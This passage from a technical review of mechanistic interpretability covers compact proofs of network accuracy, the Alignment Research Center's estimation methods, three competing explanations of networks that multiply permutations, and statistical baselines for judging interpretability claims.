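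Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that understanding makes proofs shorter. But the count of unexplained dimensions depends on the proof strategy and doesn't reflect whether that strategy succeeds. The proofs that guarantee 70.2% and 0.0003% both leave about 2¹³ dimensions unexplained, so the count means little without the guarantee.

The tightness of the guarantee is better evidence about faithfulness. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the attention table with a simpler one in which attention depends only on the size of the attended number. Among the 151 networks, those for which this simplification was more accurate tended to get tighter guarantees from proofs of the same length. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the simplification's accuracy explained 41% of the variance in the guarantee.

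The trend reverses across different kinds of proof, and those that reflect more understanding give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because a proof that uses more of the explanation also discards more of the network's detail, some of which matters.

### How small errors compound

The attention table is a product of several weight matrices. Simplifying the finished table causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

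Suppose an explanation leaves 1,000 errors in a score, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, the total error is typically about 0.3, but if they all have the same sign, it is 10. A right answer that leads by 5 points is safe in the typical case, but a proof has to allow for a total error of 10 unless it can rule that out.

There may be no shorter way to prove that the errors don't line up than to add them up. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks and name it as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

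They are only partly right to argue that difficulties in proving things about a network are really difficulties in understanding it. A weak guarantee may instead reflect weak algebra. The averaging trick, for example, doubled the guarantee without adding anything to the claim that the network attends to large numbers and copies them. So a loose guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, although a short proof with a tight guarantee is strong evidence for one.

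### Worst-case and random replacement

Gross and colleagues describe their method as "pessimal ablation" because a proof in effect replaces the unexplained parts with the values that do the most damage. Ordinary ablation and causal scrubbing use average or randomly chosen values instead.

The XOR difference network shows how much stricter this is. Ablating its first hidden unit leaves accuracy between 69% and 75%, depending on the replacement. If an adversary may choose either of the unit's two possible activations for each input, accuracy falls to 25%, because the network still answers correctly only for the input (+1, −1).

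The strictness helps with rare inputs, because a proof has to account for mechanisms that a random sample would probably miss. The Max-of-4 proofs also bound accuracy separately for different groups of inputs, so they give a guarantee for any other distribution over the same inputs, including one chosen by an adversary. The guarantee may be weak if that distribution favours the groups with weak bounds.

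A wrong account of a network can still be used to prove the network's accuracy. In the difference network, taking the larger of the two activations gives the same result as adding them on every input, so someone who believes the network takes the larger can prove the same accuracy as someone who knows it adds them. The proof guarantees the accuracy, but it supports the account only as far as the accuracy depends on the account being correct.

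### Attempts on larger models

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one kind of network, and later researchers did the same for networks trained on permutation groups. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a network that learns a set of features and uses a few of them at a time to reconstruct another model's activations at many layers at once.

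The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer. If a layer can stretch differences by at most a factor K, and the features fail to predict that layer's own step by at most δ, then

new error ≤ K × old error + δ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound grows from 0.01 after one layer to 10.2 after ten. Part of δ comes from interactions between features, because the proof assumes that a single feature drives each hidden unit, when several usually contribute.

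The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. The bounds were vacuous for the whole model, but not within a single layer of hidden units. In standard crosscoders, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total input from features to a typical hidden unit. Penalizing interactions during training raised this share to 60% and left reconstruction almost as good. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each hidden unit in one layer preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without it. The 63% figure is an average over sampled text, not a guarantee, but it suggests that researchers can train explanations to be easier to prove things about.

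Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a more limited result about larger models. It concerns the simpler replacements that researchers often use to explain part of a model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs one layer's activations from a few active features. They took a region of activations around a sentence, meant to cover rewordings with synonyms, and proved an upper bound on the difference between the replacement and the original anywhere in that region. They also searched for inputs that made the difference large, which gives a lower bound on the maximum difference.

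In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap wasn't just a weakness of the proof method. Training a sparse autoencoder with verification in mind lowered the proven limit by about 90% in one middle layer. Even then, the proof could guarantee a top-20 place for only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features. The paper attributes this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of single-word substitutions.

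These results don't combine into a guarantee for a whole model. Current verifiers can't track a set of inputs through all the model's layers, so Ladner and Althoff checked the layers one at a time, building each layer's region from activations they had computed.

### Estimating without a guarantee

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones might solve the problem of compounding errors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, is pursuing this approach. The Center treats an explanation as a way to estimate a network's average output from its weights, and asks whether the estimate is more accurate than random sampling using the same amount of compute.

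Suppose the inputs to the XOR difference network are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Then (x₂ − x₁)/√2 also has a standard normal distribution, and each hidden activation averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The average output is therefore 0.80 − 0.71 = 0.09. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 3,600 random inputs for a typical error of 0.01.

The motivation is to estimate the probability of disasters too rare to find by sampling. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one case. Someone who knows the detector's structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the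 results.

However, this estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A proof can't fail this way. The center replies that any such correlation has a structural cause, which a better explanation would include. That may be true, but someone still has to find the cause.

The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network architecture has a suitable estimation method. Given an explanation of a particular network that is roughly no longer than the network's weights, the method should do at least as well as sampling for any amount of compute. The method has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply state the average output.

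The method must also be "mechanistic", a term the center has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic method never assumes that unseen inputs resemble those already seen. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked, out of 2ⁿ, and there is no structural reason to expect the rest to average anything but zero. A mechanistic estimate of the overall average is then 100/2ⁿ, whereas treating the 100 inputs as a representative sample would give 1.

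### Results on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for networks with random weights, several hidden layers and normally distributed inputs. Their method describes the distribution of activations with statistics called cumulants, which it computes layer by layer without running the network on any input. The simplest version tracks the average of each activation, and versions that need more computation add the correlations between pairs, triples and groups of four.

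The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of the method reaches a given small error with fewer operations than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks 256 units wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked groups of four did worse than sampling. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, and the unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling, according to a footnote in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper.

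The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed the last layer so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded 3, and gave the method about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 random samples. It estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%, whereas that many random samples would usually include no such event.

These networks are random and have learned nothing, so the method needed no explanation of them. The results show that deducing an average from weights can beat sampling, but they don't test whether explaining learned structure helps. The center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with each step of training as the inductive step. Training can make particular high-order correlations important, and the current method would miss them.

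### Small networks that resist explanation

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The center has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

The smallest network the paper describes has ten weights, reads two numbers and is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. A hand-built version that makes no errors ends with the hidden activations max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁), where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. For the inputs 3 and 5, these are 2 and 0, which shows that the second number is larger, so the network reports the first position, which holds the smaller number.

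The trained network only approximates this. Its output has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different coefficients in each of six regions of the input plane. In four regions, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the answer is always right only if the coefficients are equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The resulting errors fill a thin wedge that covers about one in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This estimate takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs.

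The center also asks whether anything about the network's success remains surprising. It assigns a number of bits to every fact in an explanation that would be unlikely by chance. Here the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, the four comparisons add 4, and the two near-equalities add 22, for a total of 40. A network counts as fully understood if the total is no more than the bits of selection that training applied to it. The center thinks 40 bits is plausibly within that limit, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but it didn't measure the limit.

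A network with 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5% was harder. The center roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries, and believes it more or less understands this network, the largest for which it could say so.

The next network the center put substantial effort into has 432 weights and 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. The center worked out what five of the units do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another tracks how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. A third tracks how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far, and the other two do the same but each leave out one earlier number. Most of the remaining 11 units have dense connections and no simple description.

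The center extended the pattern to build a 99% accurate network by hand. But this network has 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's 16 don't correspond to any of them, so it shows how a network could do the task without explaining how the trained one does. The approximations also leave errors that matter more for the more complex units. Checking every region, as with the ten-weight network, would take too long, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the input. The center says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

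*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the center's plan to watch a network during training and record structure as it forms, because the finished weights might not reveal it. Most cryptographers believe that a finished program can similarly hide its algorithm from anyone who inspects only the code. But he writes that the center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

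## Three explanations of the same small network

In 2023 and 2024, three teams explained how the same kind of small network multiplies permutations. Two teams proposed different algorithms, and each had experiments that seemed to confirm its own. The third team found structure that both had missed and tested its account with compact proofs. We can therefore check which tests distinguished the accounts.

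### Permutations of three objects

A permutation rearranges a set of objects. Three objects in places 1, 2 and 3 have six permutations, including the one that leaves every object in place. We multiply two permutations by carrying out one after the other, and the product ab means b first, then a. Suppose b swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and a swaps those in places 2 and 3. Then ab moves the object in place 1 to place 2, then to place 3. The order matters because ba moves the same object to place 2 instead.

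Permutations form a group because multiplying two of them gives another, the bracketing of a longer product makes no difference, one permutation changes nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the two permutations that leave place 1 alone. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. If that permutation is applied second, the result is a left coset, which here contains every permutation that sends the object in place 1 to a particular place. If it is applied first, the result is a right coset, which here contains every permutation that sends the object in a particular place to place 1.

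A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. If we put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation becomes a rotation or reflection of the plane, which we can write as a 2-by-2 matrix. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. The sign is a simpler irreducible representation. It is +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.

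| Permutation | Places 1, 2, 3 move to | Sign | Effect on the triangle | Trace | Objects left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1, 2, 3 | +1 | None | 2 | 3 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 2, 1, 3 | −1 | Reflection | 0 | 1 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 | Reflection | 0 | 1 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 2 | −1 | Reflection | 0 | 1 |
| Cycle forwards | 2, 3, 1 | +1 | Rotation by 120° | −1 | 0 |
| Cycle backwards | 3, 1, 2 | +1 | Rotation by 240° | −1 | 0 |

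Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs of permutations. The "standard" representation of these permutations consists of 4-by-4 matrices that permute five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, as the triangle matrices permute three corners.

The networks take two permutations, a and b, and score every permutation c as a candidate for the product:

score(c) = bias(c) + Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · max(0, lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b))

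Each hidden unit i has three tables of 120 numbers, one for the left input (l), one for the right input (r) and one for the output (u). An explanation has to account for the numbers in these tables and for how the units work together.

### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies representation matrices. Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of a, the steps are:

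1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹.

With the triangle matrices, the trace is 2 if c is the right answer and 0 or −1 otherwise. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the Clock algorithm's score, so the account extends the Clock to every finite group.

The team examined one network of 128 hidden units in detail and found several kinds of evidence:

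- The network's scores had a correlation of 0.767 with the trace for the standard representation and 0.509 with the trace for the sign. The two traces are uncorrelated, so the squares of these numbers add up, and together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only this part of the scores lowered the loss by 70%.
- The input tables could have varied in 120 independent ways but used only 17, which correspond to the 16 entries of a standard matrix and the sign.
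- Of the hidden units, 119 used the standard representation, seven used the sign and two were never active. The team could recover the matrix ρ(ab) from the activations almost exactly.
- Ablating the standard ρ(ab) component of the activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly. Ablating the components for ρ(a) and ρ(b) alone made no difference.

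These results support each other less than they seem to. The scores are a linear function of the hidden activations. If the scores contain the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹, the activations must contain entries of ρ(ab), and ablating those entries must remove the trace from the scores. Both would hold however the network computed ρ(ab), so finding ρ(ab) in the activations and ablating it adds little evidence that the network multiplies matrices.

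Multiplication was the weakest part of the account. Only 11.3% of the variance in the standard units matched ρ(ab), compared with 76.7% for ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. Chughtai and colleagues worked out explicitly how a layer of max steps could multiply 1-by-1 matrices, but not the 4-by-4 matrices that most of the units used.

They also trained 50 networks from different random starting weights. The networks learned the standard representation much more often than a variant called standard-sign, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. Their account didn't explain this difference. The two representations have matrices of the same dimensions, and standard-sign would have given better performance for the same total size of weights.

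### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks with the same design on the same task. When they plotted the left and right tables of a single unit, they found only a few distinct values, each belonging to one coset of a subgroup. The group of permutations of five objects has 156 subgroups, few enough to test every unit against all of them. Across these networks and another 100 trained on six objects, over 99.2% of the units followed the cosets of some subgroup at least partly, and most did so almost exactly.

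A unit built this way can test whether the product ab moves an object from place j to place i. The permutation b moves the object from j to some place, and a fills i from some place. The product moves the object from j to i exactly when these two places are the same. If we number the places, the left table can hold the number of the place from which a fills i, and the right table can hold minus the number of the place to which b moves the object. The two entries sum to zero when the places match.

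In the earlier example, b moves the object in place 1 to place 2, and a fills place 3 from place 2. If places 1, 2 and 3 have the numbers 1, 0 and −1, the unit for j = 1 and i = 3 adds 0 and −0 and outputs 0. The unit for j = 1 and i = 2 adds −1 and −0, because a fills place 2 from place 3. This sum is negative, so the max step turns it into 0. The network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect this mismatch.

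An active unit therefore shows that the product does not move j to i, and the unit's output table lowers the scores of permutations that do. With enough such units, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well. For example, they showed that a network's scores will also correlate with the trace if it in effect counts how many cosets a candidate shares with the right answer. In the triangle table, the number of objects left in place is always the trace plus 1, so counting the objects that c and ab send to the same place ranks the candidates exactly as the matrix account does.

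Cosets can also explain why the weights concentrate on a few representations, since a table that is constant on cosets can only involve certain representations. The team found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied representation matrices, except for the sign representation.

They also had some evidence that favoured cosets. Units that detected the same coset had output tables with an average correlation of 81.4%. For units that detected cosets of different but related subgroups, the average was −0.2%, even though such units often used the same representation. This is hard to explain if the network's computation is based on representations.

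Their ablations also succeeded. Removing every unit that failed their coset criterion left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

### Interventions on a network without cosets

Because more than one theory can fit observations, Stander and colleagues also made targeted changes to their 128 networks, and the effects matched their predictions. They predicted that swapping the left and right tables would destroy performance, because the tables hold different information. Reversing the sign of one table should do the same, but reversing both should be harmless, because matching numbers would still cancel. Replacing the max step with the absolute value should help, because each unit would then detect every mismatch. Noise that pushed the sums up should do more damage than noise that pushed them down.

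Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then made the same changes to 128 networks that had learned addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group, so the coset account can't be true of these networks.

| Change | Accuracy, permutations | Loss, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 | Loss, addition modulo 53 |
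|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap left and right tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse sign of left table | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse sign of both tables | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Absolute value instead of max | 100% | 0.0000000000004 | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

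The modular networks started with a higher loss because they had trained for fewer steps, but every substantial effect went in the same direction.

The identity max(0, x) = ½x + ½|x| explains the most distinctive results. In Wu and colleagues' circuit, described below, the ½x terms from different units cancel, so only the absolute values affect the scores. Replacing the max step with |x| therefore doubles the useful signal and makes a correct network more confident. Reversing the signs of both l and r leaves |l + r| unchanged. The interventions showed that the networks depend on |l + r|, which is true of some networks that use cosets and some that don't.

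The improvement from the absolute value still counts somewhat against the matrix account, which gave no reason to expect it. But it doesn't favour cosets over other mechanisms with the same property.

Someone could defend the coset account by loosening the definition of a coset. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* introduces "approximate cosets", which exist even when the modulus is prime. In a network that adds modulo 66, a unit with a cosine of frequency 11 depends only on a number's remainder after division by 6, so it is constant on exact cosets. With a modulus of 67, the same cosine gives slightly different values to numbers with the same remainder. The paper defines an approximate coset as a run of numbers spaced by a step size that suits the unit's frequency.

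This definition covers the networks that add modulo 53, but it is easy to satisfy. A run can have almost any length, so any unit that follows a single cosine will be active on some run. Networks that add modulo 66 provide better evidence, because they learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than they learned other frequencies. The paper conjectures that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on every group, but it didn't test groups between modular addition and permutations.

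### What both accounts had missed

The coset account doesn't specify which number belongs to each place, what the output tables contain beyond being lower on one coset, or what the bias does. These details matter because, for example, if two places had almost the same number, a unit would barely respond to some mismatches. Wu and colleagues looked for the missing details by studying how different units' tables were related.

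They found that the units form complete sets. For the standard representation of five objects, a set has one unit for each pair of places i and j, 25 in all, though sometimes several units together act as one. Every unit in the set uses the same numbers for the five places. The output table of the unit for i and j has one low value for all the permutations that move j to i, and one higher value for the rest.

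With three objects, nine units are enough, and we can calculate exactly what they do. Let v(k) be the number for place k, and let π = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the "do nothing" permutation exactly when c = ab. Adding up the nine units gives

score(c) = constant − Σₖ max(0, v(π(k)) − v(k))

The sum adds a penalty for each place k that π sends to a place with a higher number. If the numbers are all different, every permutation except "do nothing" sends at least one place to a higher number, so only the right answer avoids a penalty. With the numbers 1, 0 and −1, the penalty is 0 for the right answer, 1 for two of the wrong answers and 2 for the other three. The penalties depend only on π, so they are the same for all 36 inputs.

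Instead of places, the general version uses a set of points that the matrices of a representation ρ permute. Wu and colleagues call this a ρ-set. The triangle's corners are one example. In the weights of networks trained on other groups, the researchers found the corners of a tetrahedron and of an icosahedron.

The ρ-set account explains both earlier teams' findings. Chughtai and colleagues had observed that each input table is a fixed combination of the entries of a representation matrix, and Stander and colleagues had observed that each table is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a table with both properties must come from a ρ-set. The earlier teams had described individual units correctly, but neither had worked out how the units combine.

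The nine-unit network also shows why the matrix account seemed to fit so well. Its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the trace for the triangle matrices, so the trace explains 80% of their variance, although the network never computes a product of matrices. If we keep only the part of the scores that the trace explains, the correct answer's lead over the next-highest score grows from 1 to 1.33, which lowers the loss. Chughtai and colleagues saw a similar improvement in their network. In this example, the discarded part is a real consequence of how the network works, so the lower loss does not show that it was noise.

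The account also explains why the networks tended to learn the standard representation. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs 25 units for the first and 100 for the second. More generally, the smaller a representation's smallest ρ-set, the more often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned it. Wu and colleagues already knew these frequencies, so they did not predict them in advance, but neither of the earlier accounts explained them.

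### Proofs on 100 networks

To test the accounts more strictly, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and tried to prove that each was accurate. Their compact proofs have four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far the right answer leads in the idealized network. In the ρ-set account the lead is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
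3. For each input, bound how much the scores of the real and idealized networks can differ.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

All 100 networks were perfectly accurate, so an ideal explanation would guarantee 100%.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not given |
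| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it on inspection | 91.7% | Not given |

The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks (at least 95% for 45 of the 100) and 0% for most of the rest, so the average of 50.4% doesn't describe a typical network. The 55 networks that fit the account averaged 91.7%, and they contribute the entire overall average (0.55 × 91.7% = 50.4%).

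Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found two main causes. In some networks, the units in a set didn't all use the same numbers. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, so training may have left them at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of places had no unit. The 91.7% figure leaves out networks with either problem, so it measures how good the explanation is where it applies. The overall average is the fairer measure of how often it applies.

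Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks, but all 100 fit both earlier descriptions of individual units. Checking only those descriptions would not have revealed that anything was missing. The researchers found the gaps when they tried to prove accuracy and failed.

They are more cautious about the 0% for the coset account. Some of the proof's worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and turning an informal explanation into a proof requires judgement, so they don't treat a vacuous guarantee as strong evidence against an explanation. The coset account was accurate about individual units, but the 0% does not reflect that.

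The ρ-set proof is only about three times faster than checking every input, but the advantage would grow with the size of the group. For a fixed number of hidden units, the proof takes time proportional to the square of the number of permutations, while checking every input takes time proportional to the cube.

### What training theory has added

More recently, He, Wang and colleagues studied why training produces this structure. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), they proved that, for any finite group, training drives each hidden unit to a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has a distinct one). Training also reduces the coefficient matrices for the unit's three tables to rank one, the simplest possible form, and makes the output table's matrix proportional to the product of the other two. Wu and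 colleagues had observed almost exactly these relations in their trained networks.

The theorem covers networks that square each unit's input instead of using the max step and are trained on every pair of elements. It also replaces the true loss with an approximation that holds while the scores are small. The proof that the resulting network always answers correctly covers only groups in which the order of the elements doesn't matter, such as modular addition, although experiments suggest that the result holds more widely.

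For those groups, the theory also predicts the scores of wrong answers. In a very wide network, the right answer a + b should get a score of 2, while 2a and 2b should each get 1 and all other answers 0, apart from an overall scale and a shared constant. If a network adds 3 and 5 modulo 15, for example, the highest-scoring wrong answers should be 6 and 10.

The theorem does not explain the complete sets of units. Under its approximation, each unit trains independently, so the theorem gives no reason for 25 units to share the same five numbers. This shared structure also distinguished the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain from many of those they couldn't.

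Findings also differ on which representations networks favour. In experiments on permutations of four objects, He and colleagues found that larger representations were more common, because random starting weights give them an initial advantage. Chughtai and colleagues' networks never learned the largest representation for permutations of five objects. The networks differ in activation function and width, so the results don't contradict each other, but an explanation of one preference may not apply to the other.

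*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that a theorem can show that an algorithm multiplies group elements correctly, but only experiments can show that trained networks use it. This distinction applies to all three accounts. The paper adds that researchers still have to train a network to find out which representations it uses.

### Counting every account that passes

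Three teams produced three accounts of the permutation networks, but many more might have passed the same tests. Méloux and colleagues searched an XOR network exhaustively and found a total of 45,543 valid interpretations of its working circuits.

That count depends on what the test requires. An interpretation assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit in a circuit. It passed if Méloux and colleagues could divide each unit's activations into zeros and ones that agreed with the gates. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

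They then repeated the search on networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of placements for algorithms rose from eight to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The search undercounted circuit interpretations because it considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

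Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, because no single candidate was ever the simplest. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra unit in a circuit is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Adding noise to the training inputs had a mixed effect. It reduced the number of working circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

When networks with three units per hidden layer learned several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. This fits the idea that spare capacity makes room for alternative explanations. If so, the counts from a network that learned only XOR may be higher than those for networks that use most of their units.

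The circuit test was also lenient, because a circuit had to reproduce only the network's yes-or-no answers. Many circuits that give the same answers would have different raw outputs. A stricter test would reject some of them, but nobody has counted how many would remain.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every state of the network, and that researchers should give a causal justification for any part they leave out. Wu and colleagues' proofs come close to meeting this standard, because the proofs had to bound the effect of every difference between the real network and the idealized one.

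## Baselines, error bars and stated assumptions

The interventions that seemed to support the coset account became much weaker evidence for it when Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that had no cosets to use. Researchers call such a comparison a baseline. They apply a test to a network in which the explanation can't be true and check whether the explanation still passes. In several recent papers, researchers recommend routinely reporting baselines, along with error bars and a list of assumptions.

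### Networks that have learned nothing

The simplest baseline is a network with the same architecture but random weights, like the ones on which Sutter and colleagues' maps scored 100%. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this baseline with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Researchers usually have a language model describe each feature the autoencoder finds. To score the description, they show a model passages with some words marked, and it uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on the marked words.

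Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomized versions of the same models. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

In the random networks, a feature tended to respond to one particular word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which is easy to describe. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the average score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in the smallest models, so researchers who validated the score only on those models could miss the problem.

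Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because the analysis didn't correct for testing many locations at once. The proposed test applies the same method to the trained network and to a number of randomized ones, then computes

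p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomized networks)

If four of 100 randomized networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With 20 randomized networks, p is below 0.05 only if none of them matches.

The paper applied this to probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to read a property from a layer's activations.

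| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT | Layers do better | Only the middle layers do better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Even the initial word vectors do much better | The final layers do better |

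Even with this result for film reviews, BERT's layers may contain information about sentiment. A word like "awful" reveals the sentiment before the network has done anything, and much of that information survives a pass through random layers. The baseline separates this information from what the network computes.

Different baselines isolate the effects of different layers or stages of training. The test on place names kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the later layers, so it measured what those layers added. Researchers can also randomize a single layer or use a partly trained network as the baseline.

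*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is still a weak test. An explanation can fit a trained network much better than a random one and still be wrong. The networks that add modulo 53 were a more demanding baseline for the coset account because they had learned a closely related task.

### Which published circuits pass

In *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues ran three strict tests on six circuits:

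- Equivalence: the isolated circuit should outscore the full network on about half of the prompts, within ten percentage points.
- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full network's.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection, which they estimate by adding random paths to the circuit and removing parts of them.

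| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of the letter x | Compiled from a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled from a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in code documentation | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
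| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits were far from minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on how well each approximated GPT-2. But both circuits approximated GPT-2 significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections, so the original researchers had found connections that matter for these tasks.

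Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't show a violation, which is easy with little data. Under a simple binomial test, a circuit that outscored the network on eight of ten prompts would pass the equivalence test, but one that did so on 80 of 100 would fail. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real violation. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored five points too high on half the prompts and five too low on the rest would pass, while one that always scored a thousandth of a point too low would fail.

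### A worked confidence interval

A confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail because it shows how far the true average could plausibly be from the measured one. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) computed intervals for several versions of the indirect-object circuit. Each test ran GPT-2 on an altered prompt, copied in the circuit's activations from the original prompt, and measured what share of the model's original preference for the right name returned. Asiaee counted shares below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1.

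For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the average over 2,000 tests was 0.972. If the researcher fixed the number of tests, n, in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 4,000) ≈ 0.030

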